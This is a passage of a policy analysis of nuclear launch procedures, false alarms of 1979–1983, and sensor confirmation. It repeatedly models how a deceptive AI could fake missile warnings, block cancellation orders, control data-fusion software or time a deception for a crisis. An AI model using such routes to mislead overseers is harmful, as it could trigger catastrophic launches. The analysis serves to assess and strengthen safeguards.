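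Changing the exercises may matter more than changing the guidance. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said American policy assumed that the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but "at the operational level it was never accepted". Officers designed a procedure that pushed presidents to launch early, a practice known as "jamming" the president. Blair reported that officers still jammed the president in exercises about five years after the Obama administration's 2013 instruction to reduce the role of launch under attack.

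In *Eliminate Launch on Warning*, Phillips and Starr propose a version that would delay retaliation by only a few minutes. Crews would complete every launch step except the last while the reported missiles were in flight. If no explosion occurred when the first missiles were due, the crews would stand down.

Phillips and Starr argue that giving up launch on warning needs no treaty, verification or matching step by the other side. A country that fires on a false warning starts a real nuclear war and will probably be destroyed in it, so the change protects the country from its own mistake whatever its rival does. The country remains exposed to its rival's mistakes, so they estimate that a change by one side would remove about half the risk of accidental war.

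The argument is sound, but the estimate assumes that both countries are equally likely to make the mistake. If the yearly chance is *a* for the United States and *b* for Russia, and both are small, the total is about *a* + *b*. A change by the United States alone removes *a*. Russia has less time to check a warning, so *b* may well be larger than *a*, in which case the change would remove less than half the total.

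Phillips and Starr consider verification undesirable, because an attacker who can't confirm the change still has to fear a prompt launch. NTI's *Building Global Security by Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* instead recommends that the United States and Russia coordinate a change in alert status and agree on how to confirm it. A country can avoid launching by mistake without such proof, but it needs the proof if its safety also depends on its rival changing.

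A deceptive AI could exploit one part of the Phillips and Starr plan. To ensure retaliation if the command posts were destroyed, bomb detectors would signal the silos directly, and the missiles would launch if the president had already given provisional authority. An AI that had talked the president into giving that authority would then need only a false report of an explosion to cause a launch, and no person would have a chance to question the report. A ride-out policy that leaves the decision to a person after the expected impact avoids this weakness.

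Neither version protects against a forged order, because the missiles would still be ready.

### Ordering a response that can be cancelled

A president who fears being killed before an attack is confirmed could order retaliation at once, to be carried out a few hours later by submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, which warns the United States and Canada of missile attacks, calls this "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. If no attack had taken place, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and the president had died, the retaliation would go ahead.

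Winnefeld wants to prevent two disasters: a president doubting a real attack and failing to respond, and a president firing missiles at a country that hasn't attacked. His option would require new war plans and a reliable way to cancel orders. The launch message might need little change, since it already specifies a launch time.

He acknowledges one remaining risk, which is that the president orders a response to a false warning and then either the command system fails or the president is incapacitated with no successor available. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable if the events are unrelated.

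A deceptive AI could cause both the false warning and the failure to cancel the response. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a president ordering a delayed response to a false warning is one in 1,000 in a given year, and the chance of being unable to cancel that order is one in 10,000. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in ten million. If the AI that faked the warning could also block the cancellation, the chance of both could be close to one in 1,000.

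The order could instead lapse unless someone confirmed it. A blocked message would then prevent a launch, but so would a real attack that destroyed the command system. Either rule requires someone to decide in advance what happens if no message arrives, and an AI able to interrupt communications could exploit the first rule to cause a launch.

Winnefeld would also let a president who was certain of an attack launch immediately. His option therefore helps a president who has doubts, but a successful deception may leave the president with none.

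A stricter rule would make the delay compulsory by having crews reject any order with a launch time less than, say, six hours away. This would also give some protection against forged orders. Blair notes that Strategic Command receives a launch order at the same time as the crews, and that any attempt to stop it would almost certainly come too late. With six hours, Strategic Command's officers could recognise an order the president had not given and cancel it, provided the cancellation reached every crew, including those on submerged submarines. But the delay would exist only in the crews' instructions, so a convincing message changing those instructions could remove it.

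### Requiring a second official to agree

Senior officials have twice tried to add themselves informally to the launch procedure, with instructions that officers would not have been obliged to follow. Knight-Boyle recounts that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour in 1974, told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term.

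Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University have proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a launch order really came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Blair valued this plan partly as protection against a cyber intruder who forged the president's commands and codes. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that any first-strike order was valid and legal.

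But the plan doesn't apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Proposals to involve more people generally separate first use from retaliation in this way, according to *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article. An AI that fabricated an attack would therefore both remove the check and create a reason to launch.

Gronlund, Wright and Fetter closed this gap in a 2018 proposal that Blair quotes. Any nuclear use, including a response to a warning, would need the agreement of the president and the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. If the Pentagon couldn't reach the other two in an extreme emergency, the decision could revert to the president alone. This exception answers the objection that a missing official might prevent retaliation, but an AI that could cut the communication links might trigger it and leave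 the president to decide alone.

A second official who hears the same corrupted briefing as the president may make the same mistake. Suppose a false briefing has an even chance of convincing any one person. Three people judging from independent information would all be convinced one time in eight. If all three heard the same briefing, and its quality largely determined whether they believed it, they could all be convinced close to half the time. Blair similarly objects that adding people does nothing about the lack of time and information. The best reply is to give the second official separate staff and a separate line to the warning crews. Even without these, a second person might ask a question that the president didn't.

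A veto also faces constitutional objections. Knight-Boyle doubts that the courts would let an unelected official overrule the commander-in-chief, and points out that a defense secretary owes the job to the president. The Speaker is elected and doesn't depend on the president for the job, but giving the Speaker a veto would not resolve the dispute over the president's powers.

### Which failures each proposal removes

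| Proposal | Changes needed | Warning | Advice | Order | Single points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-out | Guidance, war plans and training | Strong protection against false missile reports | More time to question it | None | Relies less on one quick briefing, but more on links that survive an attack |
| Optional delay | War plans and a way to cancel | Protects a president who has doubts | Time to correct it | None; a forger would choose immediate launch | Retaliation relies less on the links, but cancellation relies on them |
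| Compulsory delay | Launch rules and a way to cancel | Protection if cancellation works | Time to correct it | Time to notice a forgery | No single briefing is final, but cancellation relies on the links |
| Second official, first use only | A law or presidential directive, and new launch steps | None against a fabricated attack | A check on advice to strike first | Protects against a forged first-strike order | Ends sole authority for first use |
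| Two successors, any use | The same, with links to both | Little if all hear one briefing | Some if their information is separate | Strong, unless the exception applies | Ends sole authority, except in an emergency |

None of these changes provides a second briefing by itself. Combining ride-out with a second official would help, because it would leave time to reach that person and compare separate accounts.

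### If the attack is real

Waiting is most dangerous if the attack destroys the people and communication links needed to order retaliation. Blair thought a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have done this during the Cold War, and that the weakness persisted. Phillips and Starr reply that an attacker is deterred unless it can be almost certain of preventing retaliation. They count about 2,000 ready warheads on each side and estimate that 100 of them, or five per cent, could destroy the attacker if someone could still order their use.

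Blair proposed building a command system that can last as long as the submarines. He estimated that annual spending on command, communications and warning would have to rise from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. Until such a system existed, a president who chose to ride out an attack would accept a greater risk of being unable to retaliate.

Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with the same problem by authorising senior commanders in advance to retaliate if Washington was destroyed. According to Blair, Bill Clinton withdrew that authority in about 1993. Restoring it would make waiting safer in a real attack, but it would also increase the number of people a deceptive AI could trick into launching.

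Riding out an attack before retaliating would risk losing most of the silo missiles, though supporters of this policy would rely on the submarines instead. Weaver says launch on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack, because in a crisis the United States could send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. Knight-Boyle warns that a rival might see those preparations as a threat.

Blair reports that analysts at the Pentagon's in-house think tank defended launch on warning by arguing that Russia would be less confident of controlling a war if an American president might overreact within minutes. He thinks launch on warning is too unreliable and dangerous for that benefit to justify it. The argument is even weaker against a deceptive AI, which might be trying to provoke an overreaction.

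The hardest objection to answer is that a president could abandon any of these policies with one order. Knight-Boyle notes that a new administration could easily overturn its predecessor's changes, and doubts that any president would limit their own power. Phillips and Starr accept that their change is easier to reverse than de-alerting, and propose it as an immediate measure until something more permanent is possible.

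Blair's earlier estimate that restoring launch-on-warning procedures would take many days applies to the whole system of plans and training. A president convinced that missiles were coming might not need that system. Crews would still be on duty, the remaining strike options would be available, and a valid order could launch silo missiles within minutes. Ride-out would give advisers a strong reason to tell the president to wait, but it would not physically prevent a launch if the president refused.

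## The case for better warning: confirmation by independent sensors

New procedures can't stop a president who insists on launching, and critics of de-alerting fear a race to put missiles back on alert. Some specialists would therefore improve the warning systems so that leaders hardly ever receive a false alarm. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that the Pentagon should prioritize research on attack warning, train operators for a real surprise and stop routinely classifying everything about detecting nuclear explosions.

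Defenders of high alert have good reason to like this approach, since it would make a mistaken launch less likely without making missiles slower to launch. It would also help in a real attack, and it needs no agreement with a rival. When the Pentagon defended its alert posture in 2022, it relied partly on the quality of its sensors, and it is now buying better ones. *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, a Reuters report in Gulf Times, describes a programme of nearly $15 billion for more advanced infrared warning satellites.

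Reformers don't object to better sensors, but they doubt that any warning system can be reliable enough to justify a launch within minutes. That reliability depends largely on whether the sensors are really independent of each other.

### What satellites and radars each measure

The United States guards against false warnings by requiring both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. After two alarms in June 1980, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained how the rule works in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

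An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor and compares it with the heat recorded from earlier launches. It can report a missile almost at once, but only while the motor burns. An intercontinental missile's motor burns for the first few minutes of flight. After that the warheads coast, and they give off too little heat for these satellites to follow.

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes from solid objects. It can track a warhead long after the missile's motor has stopped, and computers can use the track to predict where it will land. But a radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

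If the Soviet Union had fired land-based and submarine missiles together, satellites would have reported both before any radar did. Coastal radars would have detected the submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars would have detected the land-based missiles several minutes later. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the northern radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and later satellites gave 25 to 30. For ten minutes or more, only the satellites can report a land-based missile, so a president who insists on radar confirmation gives up a third to a half of the missile's flight time.

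In return, a single natural cause is unlikely to give the president false evidence of an attack. Sunlight may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. In October 1979 a coastal radar misidentified an old rocket body in low orbit as a submarine-launched missile. A satellite would have detected no matching launch.

Some false reports will always get through. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that may since have been replaced. The instruction states that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning, though the same satellites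 serve both purposes.

A separate network of satellite sensors detects nuclear explosions. It can't confirm an attack before the first warhead lands, but a leader who has chosen to ride out an attack would depend on it.

### Five false alarms

Warning crews often deal with odd signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences, about two a week, held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess possible threats to North America. Another 3,703 dealt with routine matters. Officers called only four conferences at the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none at the highest level, which brings in the president.

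The best-known false alarms had very different causes.

| Alarm | What failed | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Greenland radar | The radar system reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack | No figure | Staff quickly understood that the report was false |
| 1979, training data | A simulated mass attack entered the live warning computers | Six or eight minutes, depending on the account | The sensors showed no missiles |
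| 1980, computer chip | A faulty chip put 2s in place of zeros in the count of missiles | Minutes until the command posts judged it false | The sensors showed no missiles, and the displays contradicted each other |
| 1983, Soviet satellites | The satellite system reported five missiles that did not exist | No figure | The duty officer judged it a malfunction |
| 1995, Norwegian research rocket | The Russians detected a real rocket but suspected an attack | No figure | The rocket proved harmless |

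In 1960 the United States had no infrared warning satellites in service, so its radar crews could not check their readings against a second kind of sensor. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came after the satellites had entered service, and neither started with a sensor.

On 9 November 1979, test data caused computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, to show a large Soviet attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to become confident that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the time at six minutes, by which point satellites had not confirmed any missiles. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

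According to the National Security Archive, the simulated attack came from software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and it passed "inexplicably" into the live display. This differs from the popular version of the story, in which a technician loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of money.

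The 1980 alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon after, a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

The officers had reason to doubt what they saw, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

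One of these alarms probably led to the call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, one night. His assistant told him first that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call better, and stray 2s would produce a number like 2,200.

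Opinions differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States come close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly. In 1985 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, but bomber crews still started their engines, and the New York Times reported that missile crews went on higher alert. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that officers might have done more if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been worse.

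### When the second sensor shows nothing

The false report in 1983 came from a sensor system. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and the computer gave its report the highest level of confidence. Petrov, the duty officer, thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he reported a malfunction.

A second sensor that shows nothing can help an officer in that position, but only if it would have detected a real attack. Suppose the officer initially puts the chance of a real attack at 50% and has a radar that would detect a real attack 95 times in 100 and never raises a false alarm. If the radar still shows nothing once the missiles should be in view, the chance falls to about 5%. If the radar would detect only a quarter of possible attacks, the chance falls only to about 43%.

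Russia had this problem for years after the Soviet collapse. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reported in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that only one Russian warning satellite in geostationary orbit was working and that the radar network had "gaping holes". They concluded that Russia could not use these systems to reassure itself that no attack was coming. This is a strong argument for improving warning sensors, a rival's as much as one's own.

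The Norwegian alarm of January 1995 shows a limit of requiring confirmation by independent sensors, because the rocket was real. In *Route to Armageddon*, Postol (2022) plots the path of the rocket, a Black Brant XII, and shows how a high-altitude nuclear explosion could blind a Russian radar. Russian officers may have feared that the rocket was a single missile sent ahead for that purpose. Better satellite coverage could have shown them that no other missiles were following.

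The Americans had a milder scare of this kind in March 1980, when the Soviets launched four missiles during a submarine exercise and the projected path of one looked threatening. Two sensors can both correctly detect a missile in flight and still leave its purpose unclear. An AI that could not fake a missile launch might still persuade a leader that a real test was the start of an attack.

### How shared errors weaken the rule

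Suppose, for illustration, that two sensors each falsely report an attack in one out of every 1,000 equal time intervals. If their errors are independent, both make a false report in the same interval once in a million intervals (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty clock or a bad software update. These shared errors occur once in 10,000 intervals (1/10 × 1/1,000). Coincidental errors are so much rarer that the joint rate is also about once in 10,000. The confirmation rule therefore lets through about 100 times as many errors as it would if the sensors were independent, even though each sensor's own error rate is unchanged.

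In general, if each sensor errs at a rate *p* and a share *s* of its errors has a common cause, the joint rate is

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)².

The first term covers shared errors and the second covers coincidences. The last column below shows how often a joint false report would occur if each interval lasted an hour.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Joint false reports | Average time between them |
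|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 10 years |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 14 months |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 | 12 weeks |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks |

Adding sensors does little to prevent errors that share a cause. If all errors were independent, a third sensor would reduce the joint error rate from one in a million to one in a billion, but if a tenth of the errors affected all three sensors, adding the third would leave the rate at about one in 10,000. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would help almost as much as making both original sensors ten times more accurate.

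The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that shared causes of error deserve attention, since both arose in computers that handled data from many sensors. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the communications part of that system its "single most critical element" because it controlled all incoming and outgoing messages.

### An agent where the data streams meet

The calculation assumes that sensor errors are accidental. An AI trying to cause a launch could, if it controlled the software that merges the sensors' data, make the merged report show agreement whatever the satellites and radars had detected, even if they were working perfectly. The chance of such a false confirmation would depend only on whether the AI could gain control of that software and chose to use it, not on the sensors' error rates.

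In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to NORAD and the three other main command posts, so officers at those three posts could compare NORAD's merged report with the original signals. Data from the other sensors, including the northern radars, went only to NORAD, so for a land-based attack the other posts could check the satellite data directly but not the northern radar data.

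Engineers then made the comparison easier. NORAD had been sending constant test messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one bad chip could turn a test into a false report of an attack. NORAD changed the format and gave its staff a display of what the other posts were receiving, which they had never been able to see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. GAO put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing arrangements at more than $16 million.

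These changes were designed for accidents, but the direct lines would also help against a deceptive AI. Two of the clues that showed the 1980 alarm was false, the random numbers and the contradictory displays, appeared because the fault was accidental. An AI sustaining a deception would probably keep the merged picture consistent. Officers would then depend on the remaining clue, the absence of any missile in the original sensor data, and they could use it only if that data reached them by a route the AI did not control.

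The system Hayes describes relies heavily on shared equipment. In 2011 a station in Colorado combined the satellite data into reports for both regional commanders and the national warning system, and Hayes notes that a fault or intrusion there could affect both. The instruction provided for a second station working in parallel, and for crews at the sensors to report by voice if the data lines or NORAD's computers failed. A telephone call to a radar crew is slow but might bypass corrupted software, though only if officers called when the computers seemed to be working normally.

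China may be moving towards merging more data from different kinds of sensor. The Jamestown Foundation reports Chinese interest in doing this, along with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and thinks both could undermine dual phenomenology. If one system combines the data and also assesses whether an alarm is real, officers have only that system's assessment to rely on.

### What AI could add to warning

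AI might reduce the number of false alarms that reach an officer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such checks might have caught faults like some of those that caused past false alarms.

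According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a broader Pentagon strategy from 2022 that relies on AI to organise and analyse information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and communications into the same effort. These plans show that the Pentagon is interested in merging more data, but they don't establish that AI now judges warnings of nuclear attack.

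Automation could also give the president more time by analysing signals faster, though extra time may not expose a deception that an agent keeps up. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and think it could do the same for some nuclear operations.

Whether AI weakens independent confirmation depends on where it is used. Software that checks only one sensor for faults leaves the other as an independent check on its mistakes. But if the same model filters data from both sensors, it can make the same mistake on both, even if the two copies run in different buildings.

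The earlier formula shows how this could make the whole system worse. Suppose, again for illustration, that each sensor errs once in 1,000 intervals and that 1% of those errors are shared. Both sensors then give a false report together about once in 91,000 intervals. Installing the same new AI filter in both halves each sensor's error rate to one in 2,000 but raises the shared portion to 10%, so joint false reports occur about once in 20,000 intervals. The pair would be more than four times as likely to confirm an attack that wasn't happening, even though each sensor would make half as many errors when tested on its own.

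### Why AI could make warning less reliable

There has never been a large nuclear missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a Texas National Security Review roundtable, points out that developers would therefore have to train a warning model on simulated attacks, which may differ from a real one in ways nobody has noticed. Horowitz and colleagues add that people can craft data that leads a neural network to a false answer with high confidence, or tamper with its training data. In 2019 they knew of no complete solution. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence that nobody has deceived the model.

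Officers may also trust the system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire both times, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found that the Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". In experiments, people have also trusted machine advice too much.

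*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also warns that governments might reduce the number of watch officers if they trusted the software completely, leaving nobody in Petrov's position. An officer who stayed might be less willing to doubt a system that had always been right. A filter that removed nearly all ordinary false alarms could make this worse, because crews would get less practice at rejecting them.

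The same article gives reasons to think these fears are exaggerated. Armed forces want systems that work, and they test them strictly. The difficulty of testing AI is already a major obstacle to its use in the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. The article predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their forces could retaliate after an attack. Trust may also improve with experience, since people often overrate a technology when it is new and may later underrate it.

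This is a good reason to expect caution from the United States, which has secure submarines, but a weaker reason to expect it from a state that fears a disarming strike and wants the fastest possible warning. Testing is also less useful against an AI that behaves well until a crisis, because the tests would mostly measure its ordinary errors.

False negatives matter too. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing an attack could push states to adopt AI more quickly and widely. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews confused by stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed. An AI that dismissed alarms too readily would weaken deterrence, and its operators would then face pressure to make it more sensitive.

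### Fail-safe reviews

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for every nuclear-armed country to examine how AI affects its nuclear systems. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use.

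Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also thinks reviewers must look beyond the command system, because AI used for intelligence, cyber operations and decision support can affect how leaders interpret a warning. Neither advanced AI developers nor nuclear officials could do the review alone, because the developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many of the officials don't understand advanced AI.

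The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest starting with a review that traces each sensor's data to the officers who use it and marks every place where two streams depend on the same software, supplier or model. The review could then test whether officers would notice if the merged picture contradicted the sensors. Governments could do this in secret and without a treaty. But AI software may change much more often than reviews are repeated, so the findings could soon be out of date.

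### What human control would have to include

The main public commitments on AI and nuclear weapons are to human control. The 2022 American pledge extends to actions that inform a president's decision, which ought to include warning. The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Su and colleagues found that governments broadly agree on keeping people in control but haven't defined which actions this covers. Some may mean that a person must approve each step, others that a person supervises and can intervene. The term "nuclear command, control and communications" also varies in meaning. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning and making decisions. Two governments could therefore make the same promise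 about nuclear command and disagree about whether it applies to a warning satellite.

Hayes suggests that nuclear-armed states should share their warning procedures, which would at least let them compare the checks each expects of its officers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes agreements on human involvement in early warning, and considers this an area where China and the United States share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

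Such an agreement would need to specify what information the human receives. The Patriot crews were in control when they shot down friendly aircraft, but they relied on the system that was wrong. In June 1980, officers could check data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. A promise that at least one officer will always have such data, and the authority to stop an alarm based on it, would protect against a deceptive AI better than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

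## Whether more time defeats a deception or only a false alarm

An officer who can see data from outside the faulty equipment still needs time to compare it with the alarm. Extra minutes help against a transient false alarm but may achieve nothing against a sustained deception. Reformers have generally assumed that more time means fewer mistakes, because people keep checking and faults come to light. How far these reforms protect against a hostile AI depends more on whether extra time can defeat a deception than on any other disputed question.

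### An illustrative model of waiting

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Staff take five minutes on average to find the fault behind an alarm, and a fault they haven't yet found is as likely to come to light in one minute as in the next. The share of faults still undiscovered after *w* minutes is then

exp(−*w*/5),

which falls by about 63% every five minutes. About 30% of faults survive a six-minute window, and about 0.25% survive thirty minutes. For a country that worries only about faults, the longer window removes more than 99% of the mistakes that the shorter one lets through.

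If a fifth of the false alarms are deceptions that checking never exposes, the surviving share becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−*w*/5).

| Minutes after the alarm | Unresolved, if all are faults | Unresolved, if a fifth are deceptions | Deceptions among those unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 44% | 45% |
| 10 | 14% | 31% | 65% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 21% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.25% | 20% | 99% |
| 60 | Almost none | 20% | Almost all |

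The surviving share levels off at 20% however long the leader waits. Nobody knows what the real share of deceptions would be, and many of them could eventually be exposed, but the surviving share will stay above zero whenever checking can't expose the falsehood.

Waiting can also make a deception more convincing. Suppose that of 100 alarms, 98 are faults, one is a deception and one is a real attack. This greatly overstates the share of real attacks, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. At first, the chance that a given alarm is real is 1%. After 25 minutes, fewer than one of the faults would remain on average, so the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises to about 38%. A leader who had never considered deception would put it at about 60%. Persistence helps rule out a fault but not a deception, so a leader who has experienced only faults will overestimate the chance of a real attack.

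### How decision time enters published risk models

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the same curve in a much larger model to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a mistaken warning. The model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an outcome, and it treats false alarms as arriving at random. It assumes that, in a crisis, an alarm from one type of sensor could become a serious warning if nobody had cleared it by the deadline, so decision time determines how often this happens.

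Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists the values they used. The most probable average time for staff to clear an alarm is 3.5 minutes, with a range from one to six. In a crisis, a warning of land-based missiles most probably leaves Russian leaders 16 minutes and American leaders about 20. A warning of missiles from a nearby submarine leaves the Americans just over three minutes and the Russians effectively none. With those values, about 1% of alarms about land-based missiles would still be unresolved at the Russian deadline and 0.3% at the American one. For submarine missiles, about 40% would still be unresolved at the American deadline and all of them at the Russian one.

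These differences explain why they most closely studied keeping each country's missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the paper's preprint, their median estimate of the yearly risk falls from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country credibly does this and to 0.3% if both do. Taking both countries' forces off full alert half the time lowers it to about 0.5%. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three worked, cautions that analysts must still assess how such measures would affect the risk of intentional war.

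All these estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the base case runs from 0.02% to 7% a year, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure. History doesn't narrow the range much, because 37 years without a mistaken launch is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 8%.

The main limitation of this work for assessing a deceptive AI is that the alarms it considers are accidental. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett for RAND, describes inadvertent war as beginning when a state misinterprets an event such as a training exercise, the weather or a malfunction. A deceptive AI could create a false alarm deliberately and change the evidence when an officer starts asking questions.

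The 2013 model includes one hostile act, a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance of leaders misreading it doesn't depend on decision time, partly for lack of data and partly to avoid helping terrorists. More time therefore leaves that chance unchanged, like the floor in the simple model. They judged such attacks much rarer than ordinary alarms, but warned that they might have neglected how an intelligent adversary behaves. For instance, terrorists might raise the chance of a crisis or wait until one occurs before attacking.

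That warning applies at least as strongly to an AI, and their figures show why timing matters. They assumed crises rare and short enough to fill less than 0.2% of the time, yet crises account for about half of the average estimated risk. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. Random faults occur mostly in calm periods, but a deceiver can wait for a crisis, so multiplying an average alarm rate by an average chance of launch would understate the danger it poses.

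### Waiting until the missiles are due

The strongest reply to the 20% floor is that a fabricated missile attack includes a prediction of where and when the missiles will land. If the report predicts explosions at 10:32, a state that waits until 10:45 can check on the ground whether they happened, regardless of what its screens show. Phillips and Starr built their plan for ending launch on warning around this test.

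In the simple model, the floor drops sharply soon after minute 30 if every deception is a fabricated missile attack and the test works. If only half of the deceptions are fabricated missile attacks, the floor falls to 10%.

Lengthening the window from six minutes to 25 therefore doesn't help against a deception that checking can't expose. Nearly all the benefit comes from waiting another ten minutes, past the predicted impact, because that is when the evidence arrives. A government that had more warning time but kept its plan to launch before impact would still act just before that evidence arrived. This supports ride-out much more strongly than it supports faster sensors or a longer briefing.

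The test is most decisive when the report is of a large attack. If each of ten incoming warheads had an 80% chance of exploding, the chance that none would explode is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). For a single warhead it is one in five, so the lack of an explosion doesn't rule out a dud. But a dud does no nuclear damage and leaves wreckage, and a president has time to order a search for it.

The test depends on independent reports of detonations. Phillips and Starr point to the American satellite system that detects nuclear explosions, which supplemented or replaced hundreds of ground-based "bomb alarms" near bases and cities. Russia uses optical and seismic sensors, and its backup launch system, Perimetr, already includes a form of the test. According to Phillips and Starr, Perimetr's crew transmits launch orders only if the leadership has given preliminary authorisation, all contact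 with the leadership has been lost, and different types of sensor report nuclear detonations. This protects against a false missile warning, but it still relies on sensors. A leader deciding whether to retaliate would get better evidence from a person at the supposed target, such as a base commander or a mayor, because that report doesn't pass through the warning system.

Communications have to work too, because silence is ambiguous. A familiar voice calling from a city is strong evidence that no bomb has fallen there, but a dead line could mean an explosion, a power cut or interference. If headquarters has 20 independent ways to reach the target areas, and an AI could block each with a probability of 80%, it would block all of them only about 1% of the time. If all 20 run through one network that the AI could block with the same probability, it would block all of them 80% of the time. Shared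 causes are therefore a problem at the last stage too, though governments can reduce it cheaply by arranging separate lines in advance.

The leader also has to be willing to wait, which may mean accepting the loss of silo missiles, and perhaps of his or her own life, if the attack is real. That willingness has to last, because a deceiver that adapts might explain away the missed deadline or report another wave. But once one predicted attack has failed to arrive, the leader has a strong reason to distrust the next report from the same source, so more time then makes the deception harder to sustain.

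### Deceptions that predict no explosion

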